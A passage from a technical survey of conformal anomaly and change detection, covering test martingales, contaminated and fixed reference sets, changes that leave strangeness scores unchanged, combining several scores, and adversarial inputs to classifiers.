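The ship's score can rise but never fall as its track grows, so a partial track can trigger a flag only if the completed track would too. The detector can therefore recalculate the score at every new position without increasing the chance of a false alarm, and the false-alarm cap applies to the whole voyage.

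A short, unusual manoeuvre may hardly affect the score of a long track. The sub-trajectory detector therefore moves a window along the track, compares each stretch with nearby traffic using the local outlier factor, and takes the highest value. The 2012 paper proposes this detector but does not test it. In *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015), Laxhammar and Falkman tested a faster version on real vessel tracks and found that the alarm rate was close to the chosen threshold.

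Guo and Bardera (2018), in *SHNN-CAD+*, report more detailed figures for the basic detector on 100 artificial streams of 2000 tracks each, about 1% of them abnormal. The share of all tracks flagged, shown in the table, was calculated from their other figures. The last row gives results for their own version, which sets its threshold from the data.

| Threshold | All tracks flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Flags that were right |
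|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 40.4% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.13% | 77.5% | 87.2% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.98% | 94.6% | 50.2% |
| Set from the data | 1.0% | 0.13% | 89.6% | 88.4% |

At a 1% threshold, the false-alarm rate was only 0.13%. The share of all tracks flagged was much closer to the threshold, as expected from a detector that keeps abnormal tracks in its reference data. Laxhammar's *Anomaly Detection* likewise describes the guarantee as a calibrated rate of detected anomalies, provided that the whole stream consists of independent draws from one distribution, which can include a steady share of abnormal tracks.

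This low false-alarm rate comes with a low detection rate. If 5% of tracks were abnormal and the detector flagged only 1% of all tracks, it could detect at most one abnormal track in five. Removing the confirmed anomalies from the reference data would improve detection, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate towards 1%, from two or three false alarms per stream to about 20.

Guo and Bardera's own detector differs in three ways. It compares points in the order of travel, because the original distance does not distinguish a car driving the wrong way from one driving normally. It sets the threshold at the smallest p-value among the tracks currently classified as normal, which improved detection here but means the false-alarm rate is no longer fixed in advance. It also rechecks flagged tracks when there are more of them than expected, and reclassifies a track as normal if enough similar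 ones have since arrived.

Rechecking seems a good way to handle a new shipping lane, but it could also make smugglers look normal if a group of them all took the same odd route. Guo and Bardera call the results of this step promising, but every figure in their results stayed the same when they added only this step to the original detector, so the experiments give no evidence that it helps.

### Betting against the p-values

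The letters on the foreign mail were a change in the whole stream. Flags on single inputs are a poor way to detect such a change, because even an unchanged stream keeps producing false flags. The system could raise an alarm when the recent number of flags looks too high, but checking after every input creates repeated chances for a false alarm.

A conformal test martingale tests for a change in the stream by betting on the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values are not independent and uniform. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a betting function f, which can depend on all the earlier p-values. When the new p-value p arrives, the stake is multiplied by f(p). The function can't be negative, and its average from 0 to 1 must be 1. The bet is therefore fair if the stream is exchangeable,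 because the p-values are then uniform and independent of the past.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching £C. Suppose 1000 gamblers each start with £1 and stop playing if they reach £100. The bets are fair, so together they hold £1000 on average at any time. If more than ten of them on average had reached £100, those gamblers alone would hold more than £1000 on average. A system that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often it checks.

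The power martingale uses the function f(p) = ε p^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. The braking system in the last section combined p-values with the same formula. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the stake by

0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so three in a row raise a stake of 1 to 125, which passes the alarm level of 100.

Three quarters of ordinary inputs have p-values above 0.25 and so reduce the stake. The stake typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary input, although its average stays at 1 because a few lucky gamblers win enormous amounts. After 100 ordinary inputs, a typical stake is about 4 billionths. The gambler then needs 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100, compared with three at the start. A more cautious gambler with ε = 0.95 typically loses only about 0.1% per ordinary input, but gains just 20% from a p-value of 0.01.

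The power martingale grows only when p-values are small. Another common bet multiplies the stake by 1 + η(p − 0.5), where a negative η is a bet on low p-values and a positive η is a bet on high ones. The Simple Jumper spreads its stake over five such bets and moves some of it between them after every step, so it can switch between betting on low and high p-values. All five bets miss a change that leaves the average p-value at 0.5, such as one that pushes p-values towards both 0 and 1. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved betting functions for such cases. No bet can detect a change that leaves the p-values uniform and independent.

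An alarm means that the stream is probably not exchangeable. It doesn't identify the foreign inputs or show that the system's predictions have become worse. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values that adapt to mild changes in the inputs, and tries to raise alarms only on harmful changes, such as a new relationship between inputs and labels, or inputs far outside the earlier range.

### How a growing reference set weakens the evidence

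The classic martingale adds every input to the reference data, which makes the p-values of an exchangeable stream independent. After a change, this has the same effect as adding the letters did. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect "test-time contamination". In the paper's example, the stream changed at step 300. The p-values moved sharply away from their usual average of 0.5 and then drifted back towards it, although the stream never returned to normal.

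If the martingale reaches the alarm level before foreign examples in the reference data weaken the evidence, it detects the change despite the contamination. Otherwise it may never raise an alarm. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that early changes are especially hard to detect. Early on, the reference data is small, so foreign examples soon make up a large share of it. For example, 100 foreign examples make up half of the set when added to 100 ordinary ones, but only about 1% when added to 10,000.

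Keeping the reference data fixed prevents this contamination, but the p-values are then no longer independent, and the gambler can exploit that. Suppose a reference set of 100 examples happens to contain too many odd ones. Ordinary inputs then look slightly too normal, and their p-values might average 0.53 instead of 0.50, a typical error for a set of this size. The gambler can then profit by betting on high p-values. With the best linear bet, the stake grows by about 0.5% per input and reaches 20, the alarm level for a 5% false-alarm rate, after roughly 600 ordinary inputs. Almost any fixed reference set would eventually cause a false alarm.

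### A tax on bets

Shaer and colleagues fix this by making every bet slightly unfavourable. They first calculate how far the reference data could plausibly be from the true distribution. For n reference examples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any value differs from the true share by at most

e = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

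With δ = 10%, e is 0.122 for 100 examples, 0.039 for 1000 and 0.019 for 4000. Apart from a scaling constant, their bet then multiplies the stake by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|e

The last term subtracts more from the gambler's return as the bet grows, so the gambler profits on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than e. If e is at least as large as the actual error, the gambler cannot expect to profit from a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance.

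A large change easily exceeds the tax. If the scores follow a normal distribution and their mean rises by one standard deviation, the mean p-value shifts by 0.26 from 0.5, far more than the tax of 0.039 for 1000 examples. Shaer and colleagues prove that the martingale eventually detects every fixed change whose effect exceeds the tax. If the effect exceeds it by Δ and the change occurs at the first input, the expected delay is of order (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(αΔ)), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. Halving Δ therefore makes the delay more than four times as long. Shaer and colleagues know of no such guarantee for earlier conformal test martingales.

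The false-alarm guarantee applies only to reference sets for which e is large enough. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, at least 90% of reference sets have at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm. Averaged over all reference sets, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. A smaller δ lowers this figure but increases the tax.

Shaer and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The strangeness score was the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The fixed reference set detected the corrupted images faster than the growing one when it had at least about 500 examples. With only 100, it was not faster because the penalty for its small size was too large.

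### Calculating the dependence exactly

Kuang and Xia avoid the tax by working out how the p-values from a fixed reference set depend on one another. The scores of n reference examples divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. The first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. After that, a gap becomes more likely each time a score falls into it, because this suggests that the gap covers a larger share of the distribution than it first seemed to. The probability that the t-th new score falls into a given gap is

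(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

The scores of three reference examples leave four gaps where a new score can fall. The first new score falls in the top gap, above all three, with probability 1/4. If it does, the second falls there with probability 2/5, and if that does too, the third falls there with probability 3/6. The probability that all three new scores fall there is 1/20. A gambler who treated the scores as independent would calculate 1/64 and greatly overestimate the evidence for a change.

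A predictive rank martingale bets against the exact probabilities, so its bets are fair without a correction. Averaged over all reference sets, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, with no extra δ, though it can be higher for a particular set. In every artificial test that Shaer and colleagues used, this martingale reached an 80% detection rate sooner than theirs did. A second version bets on whether scores move towards the middle or the ends of the reference range. It detected changes in spread that Shaer and colleagues' detector almost always missed because such changes leave the average p-value at 0.5. Averaging the two stakes gives a valid test for both kinds of change.

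Contamination is also a problem here, in a different form. As foreign scores accumulate in some gaps, the formula assigns those gaps higher probabilities, and the bets gain less. If the stream is foreign from the start, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). With 1000 reference examples, it halves after about 1000 inputs. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a fixed number of reference examples, any method that works for every distribution has a limited detection rate, since there is always some chance that a small reference set is itself unusual.

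### Changes that arrive late

A system usually runs normally for a long time before anything changes, and by then the gambler may have lost most of the stake. Shaer and colleagues reduce these losses by placing no bet when their method suggests a small one. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, object that the right cut-off for a small bet depends on the unknown time of the change. When they tested the method on a change of one standard deviation, its median detection delay was 24 inputs if the change came at the start and 216 if it came after 4000 ordinary inputs.

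Their own detector, published in October 2026, keeps the tax but divides the initial stake among an endless series of gamblers. One starts betting at each step, and until then its money stays in cash and loses nothing. The gambler who starts at step s receives the share

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

These shares add up to 1, so the combined game is still fair apart from the tax. The first gambler gets 37% of the money. After 4000 steps, about 8% is still in reserve, and the next gambler gets about 2.5 millionths. This is still much more than the power martingale with ε = 0.5 typically has left after only 100 ordinary inputs.

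Each gambler divides its money between cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones. It sets the proportions by averaging all possible fixed divisions, weighting each by how much it would have earned since that gambler started. This method, Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, comes from investment theory and needs no tuning. If a gambler starts just after the change, only data from the changed stream affects its proportions.

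In the artificial test with 4000 ordinary inputs, the new detector found 90% of the changes within 72 inputs, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. On ImageNet-C, with 1000 reference images and 8000 clean images before the corrupted ones, the median delay was 51 images for the new detector and 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. Within 100 corrupted images, the new detector had raised an alarm in 82% of runs, while the two older martingales, one with growing and one with fixed reference data, had raised none. The older methods were faster only when the change came after 125 images, because they place no bets during an initial warm-up period and so had lost little of their wealth by then.

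The delay still grows with the time before the change, but only logarithmically. In the artificial tests, it rose by 2.2 to 3.8 inputs each time the ordinary period became about 2.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector can avoid this growth if its chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α. For every large t, some change between steps t and 2t has an expected delay of at least the order of

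ln(t/α) / D

where D is the average evidence that each changed input provides, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. The reason is that the detector has to spread a total false-alarm probability of α over an endless future. The change could start at any of the t steps between t and 2t, so at some of them the detector can afford only about α/t, and it needs correspondingly strong evidence. With α = 5%, ln(t/α) is 9.9 for t = 1000 and 16.8 for t = 1,000,000, an increase of 70%.

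Classical change detectors avoid the growing delay by accepting false alarms at a fixed average rate, such as one per 10,000 inputs, so they are practically certain to raise one eventually. This may be the better arrangement for a mail sorter that is easy to inspect.

Liu and colleagues' method also scales poorly. For T inputs, its memory grows with T² and its total computation grows slightly faster. Their experiments used thousands of inputs, whereas a security company may judge a million files a day. The theory assumes that the stream changes once and then stays the same, although in the experiments the method also worked well on gradual changes.

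### Monitors that share their data with the learner

The detectors with fixed reference data also assume a fixed scoring function, but an online learner keeps changing, and its own prediction errors are the most readily available strangeness scores. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same errors are used both to update a forecasting system and to warn of harmful changes.

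The experiments used three large pretrained forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather. Each model forecast the next 96 values. The model stayed frozen, while a small adapter learned from recent errors how to correct its forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the adapter's errors and triggered a recovery procedure if its value reached 20, the usual threshold for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

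The monitor raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on data without added faults. Real electricity and weather data do change, so genuine changes may have caused some of these alarms. However, simulations in which nothing changed showed that the monitor can also raise false alarms, for at least two reasons.

One problem is that the forecasts overlap. A forecast made at noon covers the next 96 values, and the forecast made one step later covers 95 of them. A single unusual value therefore affects 96 successive scores, which the martingale counts as separate evidence. Han and colleagues isolated this effect by giving the scorer the true model, so that it had nothing to learn. When successive forecasts shared no outcomes, the classic martingale reached the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, which fits the expected maximum of 3. When they shared outcomes, it did so in 58 or 59 of 60.

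The adapter's own learning can also look like a change in the stream. In another simulation, the adapter gradually improved its estimate of the noise in the data. As the estimate settled, the average strangeness score rose from about 90 to its correct value of 96. Each new score tended to be higher than the earlier ones, so the martingale kept growing. Every version that learned the noise level raised alarms in all 60 runs, except those that began with the right value or had a long enough warm-up. The versions that kept the noise estimate fixed raised alarms in only 1 to 3 runs. On the real streams, though, fixing the estimate did not stop the alarms.

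Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and, in the simulation with the true model, restores the guarantee. On the real streams, Han and colleagues tried different starting offsets within each run. Across all combinations of run and offset, the share in which the classic martingale reached the alarm level fell from 63% to 3% when outcomes were available immediately, and from 67% to 4% when they were delayed. However, the monitor receives far fewer scores and so takes longer to detect a real change.

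Adaptation can also hide a change from the monitor. When a sustained change occurred, the adapter adjusted within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. The frozen model's errors stayed high and could still have triggered an alarm later. This resembles the contamination of a growing reference set, except that here the scoring function has adapted to the change.

The response to an alarm can do further damage. Some of the recovery procedures that Han and colleagues tried made the forecasts diverge, acted too often on clean data or failed when the faults continued. A system can keep learning while its monitor uses a frozen copy of the original model, a fixed reference set and non-overlapping forecasts. Comparing the adapter's forecasts with the frozen model's also shows whether the learning is worthwhile. Under the two feedback arrangements possible in practice, the adapter's were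 worse in 29 of 30 comparisons.

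## Changes that leave the strangeness scores normal

In Han and colleagues' experiments, a change went undetected because the adapter adjusted to it. Even when nothing adapts, the reference data are clean and the stream runs forever, a change can go undetected if the new inputs have the same distribution of strangeness scores as the old ones.

### Why more data does not help

A conformal detector reduces each input to a score. The p-value, the flag and the martingale all depend on the input only through that score, so the detector treats two inputs with the same score alike, however different they are.

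Very different sources can produce the same distribution of scores. Suppose the objects are points on a plane and the score is the distance from the centre. Ordinary objects lie on all sides of the centre. If the new objects all lie to the right of it, at the same distances and in the same proportions as before, the distribution of scores doesn't change.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* that if the inputs are independent and the new source gives the same distribution of scores as the old one, no martingale based on the smoothed p-values can detect the change at any sample size. The scores before and after the change are independent draws from one distribution, so the p-values stay independent and uniform. A 5% threshold flags 5% of the foreign inputs, the same share as for ordinary ones. The proof applies to any fixed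 strangeness measure, such as a trained network that no longer changes.

### A line of invisible changes

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, had earlier worked out an example with a very large change. The object is a number x and the label is a number y. Both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2. For a given x, the label then follows a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. The score is the density of y given x, and a low density counts as strange. This density has the same shape for every x and falls as y moves away from x/2, so the score ranks examples by the size of the residual

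r = y − x/2

Now suppose the means of x and y move to a and b, while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The variance of r is still 3/4, and its mean becomes b − a/2. The scores keep their distribution exactly when b = a/2. The invisible changes therefore form a line, which is also the line the system uses to predict y from x. For other variances and correlations, the condition is

change in mean of y = correlation × (σ_y / σ_x) × change in mean of x

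where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations. The point (20, 10) is on the line for this example, but (2, 2) is not. The table compares the two changes, assuming a large, fixed set of ordinary reference data.

| Means of x and y | Average residual | Flagged at a 5% threshold | Mahalanobis distance from old to new centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no change | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 21% | 2.3 |
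| (20, 10) | 0 | 5% | 20 |

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 examples before each change and 10,000 after, and monitored the p-values with the Simple Jumper. After the move to (2, 2), the martingale ended above 10²⁵⁵. After the move to (20, 10), about eight times as far, the martingale kept shrinking, although the old and new examples formed two completely separate clusters.

The Mahalanobis distance detects the larger move immediately. Its square is

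x² + (y − x/2)² / (3/4)

and the residual supplies only the second term. About 95% of ordinary examples lie within 2.4 of the centre, while the new ones lie about 20 away because of the x² term. But the Mahalanobis distance has invisible changes of its own. If every x became positive and every y lay above x/2, while x and the residual kept their usual sizes, the distances would have the same distribution as before.

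Completely invisible changes may be rare in practice, but a change can also be mostly hidden. The later paper by Hallberg Szabadváry uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to divide the difference between two sources into a part that appears in the scores and a part that does not. For the move to (2, 2), only about 7% of the difference appears in the residual scores. The martingale still grew very large over 10,000 examples, but a smaller change that is mostly hidden could take a long time to detect.

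### Do the predictions stay valid?

Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the move to (20, 10) doesn't harm the predictions, since the prediction intervals contain the true label as often as before and are no wider. The forecaster is wrong about the data only in ways that don't matter for predicting y. More generally, when the p-values belong to the true labels, their uniformity guarantees the error rate, so a change that every martingale misses leaves the overall error rate intact.

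But the example assumes that the forecaster knows the true relation between x and y everywhere. Nearly all the ordinary objects lie between −3 and 3, so a real system would have to extrapolate to reach 20. A slope estimated from 100 examples would typically be off by about 0.09. This error hardly matters at x = 1, but at x = 20 it moves the prediction by 1.7, twice the standard deviation of the residuals. Intervals that should miss 5% of the labels would then miss about half. With 10,000 training examples, a typical slope error would raise the miss rate only to about 5.5%, but this still assumes that the relation remains a straight line far outside the data. A model based on decision trees would probably predict about 1.5 at x = 20, as it does at x = 3, although the true label would be near 10.

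These errors would raise the strangeness scores and reveal the change, but only once the labels arrived. Until then, an object at x = 20 gets a credibility of 100%, like the castle among the terraced houses, so credibility cannot give an early warning.

Refitting the model does not necessarily reveal these changes. If the system includes the new example in the fit before scoring it, a distant example pulls the fitted line towards itself. With 100 earlier examples, the first example at x = 20 would typically have a residual less than half the usual size, so it would look more ordinary than most. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that constant updating might make it harder for changes to stay undetected, but calls this speculative.

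Errors can also shift from one group of inputs to another while the overall error rate stays the same. Suppose two hospitals each supply half the patients, and the system has an error rate of 5% at both. The rates could change to 0% at one and 10% at the other without changing the overall distribution of the scores. The errors can change direction too, because the size of a residual doesn't show its sign. In one of the later paper's examples, the residuals keep their usual sizes, but nearly every label lies above the predicted value. A system for pricing houses could undervalue almost every house like this while its intervals kept their stated error rate.

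The guarantee for predictions disappears if the score ignores the true label. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 92.6%, and used its highest probability as the score. When the stream switched to ordinary letters, the martingale grew exponentially. But when it switched to letters selected to have the same scores as digits, the martingale behaved as it did for digits, even though the classifier's digit labels were all wrong. Because the letters were selected for their scores, the experiment does not show that such a stream would arise by chance.

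### Scores for prediction and scores for detection

The inverse density of the label given the object, 1/p(y|x), is a good strangeness score for making predictions. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that it gives the smallest prediction sets on average among all methods that keep the promised error rate for every exchangeable source. In practice, the system has to estimate p(y|x).

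Small sets on average are not the same as caution about difficult objects. If the labels follow normal distributions whose spread σ differs between objects, the best score for prediction ranks examples by

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where ŷ is the predicted value. Compared with the score |y − ŷ|/σ, described earlier for house prices, the extra term makes the intervals for high-variance objects narrower. Tibshirani and colleagues note that this improves average efficiency at the expense of local coverage. The castle would be more likely to fall outside its interval, and the terraced houses less likely.

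The best score for detecting a change is instead the likelihood ratio q/p, where p is the density of the ordinary source and q the density of the foreign one. No other score gives a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove this in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, as a conformal version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful test between two known distributions. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) proves a second version, for choosing between two possible times of a change.

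In the example above, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the move to (20, 10) is

20x − 200

so the best detection score is simply x. The label contributes nothing. For prediction, by contrast, the best score depends only on how far the label lies from x/2. A system that uses its prediction score as a monitor has thrown away exactly the information needed to detect this change.

The best score for detecting the move to (2, 2) is x + y. A move to (5, −5) would go undetected with this score, because the distribution of x + y would stay the same. Similarly, with the score x, objects from a move to (−20, −10) would count as the least strange of all. With the likelihood ratio as the score, no part of one particular change is hidden, but other changes may be completely hidden. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) therefore considers the best score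 separately for different kinds of change.

Nobody knows q in advance, but a system can sometimes learn the ratio. Dandapanthula and Ramdas analyse completed records, which contain examples from both before and after a possible change. In one simulation, the average of 1000 numbers rose from −1 to 1 after the 400th. Their method placed the change between positions 359 and 435 with 95% confidence when it used the exact ratio, and between 324 and 424 when it used a learned one. For images, they estimated the ratio from the probabilities of a trained classifier. An online monitor has a harder task, because it has no examples from the new source until after the change. It must either assume a particular kind of change in advance or take time to learn the ratio from the first foreign inputs.

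### Combining several scores

A designer who cannot predict how the inputs will change can use several scores. Hallberg Szabadváry found that a weighted average of the prediction score and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance detects the move to (20, 10). But the average is still one number per input, so it can miss other changes.

Computing a separate p-value for each score keeps more information, but each extra test creates another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the tests. With ten martingales and a total rate of 5%, each must reach 200 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. If one of them grows by 20% per input after a change, the correction delays its alarm by about 13 inputs. The correction does more harm to flags on single inputs, because each of ten scores would need a threshold of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 reference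 examples and usually lowers the detection rate.

Boström (2025), in *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*, reports that combining the individual martingales into one works better than applying the Bonferroni correction. For example, the average of two stakes reaches 20 by the time either stake reaches 40, the level Bonferroni would require, and it gets there sooner if both stakes have grown.

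But a plain average can lose its guarantee, as Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. Each martingale is a fair game for a gambler who knows only its own p-values, but it may not be fair for someone who also uses other information to decide when to stop. In their simulation of independent zeros and ones, the conformal martingale averaged 1.39 when they stopped at the first run of five zeros, whereas a fair game would average 1.

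Choe and Ramdas restore the guarantee by discounting each stake. With their default formula, a stake that has reached 1000 counts as only about 21, and one that has reached 100 counts as 4.5. A martingale would have to reach about 2400 to bring the average of two discounted stakes to 20 on its own. With the Bonferroni correction, it would have to reach only 40, with no discount, so that correction is the better choice if the system only has to raise an alarm and a single score responds to the change.

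The discount is more useful for combining different kinds of evidence. Choe and Ramdas paired a conformal martingale with a test for dependence between successive values. Only the dependence test gained evidence when each value depended slightly on the one before, and only the conformal martingale did when the share of ones fell from 50% to 20% for 100 steps. The combined stake grew in both cases, but in the second it reached only about 100, compared with 10,000 for the conformal martingale alone. *Exchangeability Testing*, part of the documentation for the software library MAPIE, also recommends complementary tests and warns that the absence of an alarm does not prove exchangeability.

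### Features that hide a change

Whether the scores reveal a change also depends on the features they are computed from. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trained networks to produce features in which a conformal martingale detects no change, so that they would ignore irrelevant differences and still work in new surroundings. The training minimised task error plus a penalty for growth in the martingale.

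In one simulation, a robot learned from 300 demonstrations to place a block in a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl changed after each hundred demonstrations. Two martingales, one based on the raw images and the other on the features of an ordinarily trained network, rose sharply soon after the first change. A martingale based on the specially trained features stayed low. The robot that used these features also performed well with new colours, while the performance of the robot that used the ordinary features fell substantially.

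The images were the same in all three cases, so the features alone determined whether the monitor raised an alarm. Ignoring colour helps as long as colour doesn't affect the task. If the bowl and the table became the same colour, the robot might fail to find the bowl, and a monitor whose features ignore colour could miss the change.

Majumdar lists several ways in which the training can fail. The tables and bowls varied only in their amounts of green and blue, so the network might still respond to a change in red. The features might also hide the change from one detector but not from a stronger one. A separate monitor on the raw images can reduce the second risk, though it may raise alarms about harmless changes in colour.

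### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the strangeness measure can also try to give the input an ordinary score, which natural changes have no tendency to produce.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced an early conformal defence. At each layer of a neural network, the method finds the training examples whose internal features are closest to those of the new input. The strangeness score for a candidate label is the number of these neighbours that have a different label. If someone alters a picture of a panda so that the network classifies it as a school bus, its nearest neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas, which would give "school bus" a high strangeness score.

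For transformed images and images from unfamiliar classes, the method's credibility was below 10%, while the plain network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. The method also gave low credibility to adversarial inputs made with existing methods. Attacks designed against it often had to change what the image showed, but *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) found that small changes could still mislead it. The idea kept some value as a defence, since *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) used neighbours in learned features to increase the average change needed to fool a classifier.

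Later defences have similar limits. *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) detected adversarial images in a stream by running conformal martingales on a network's features. The images came from three standard methods designed to fool classifiers, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it. *HALO* (2025) improved detection of out-of-distribution images under several kinds of attack by training the detector for robustness, but this required a compromise with its performance on unaltered images.

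A detector's guarantee can hold throughout an attack while its detection rate collapses. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested WARDEN, a detector that learns from a collection of the foreign inputs it finds, adding to it only on strong evidence. As the foreign inputs imitated ordinary ones more closely, WARDEN's average false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, and almost no ordinary inputs entered the collection. But its detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, so that it flagged the imitations less than a tenth as often as ordinary inputs.

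Some defences do guarantee detection, within limits. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably refuses every adversarial input whose alteration stays within a fixed size, but it also refuses some unaltered inputs. An earlier approach guarantees instead that everything it flags is adversarial, but it can miss attacks. A size limit makes such proofs possible because it restricts what the attacker can do. The limit would not help the digit reader detect a letter O, which looks like a zero without any alteration.
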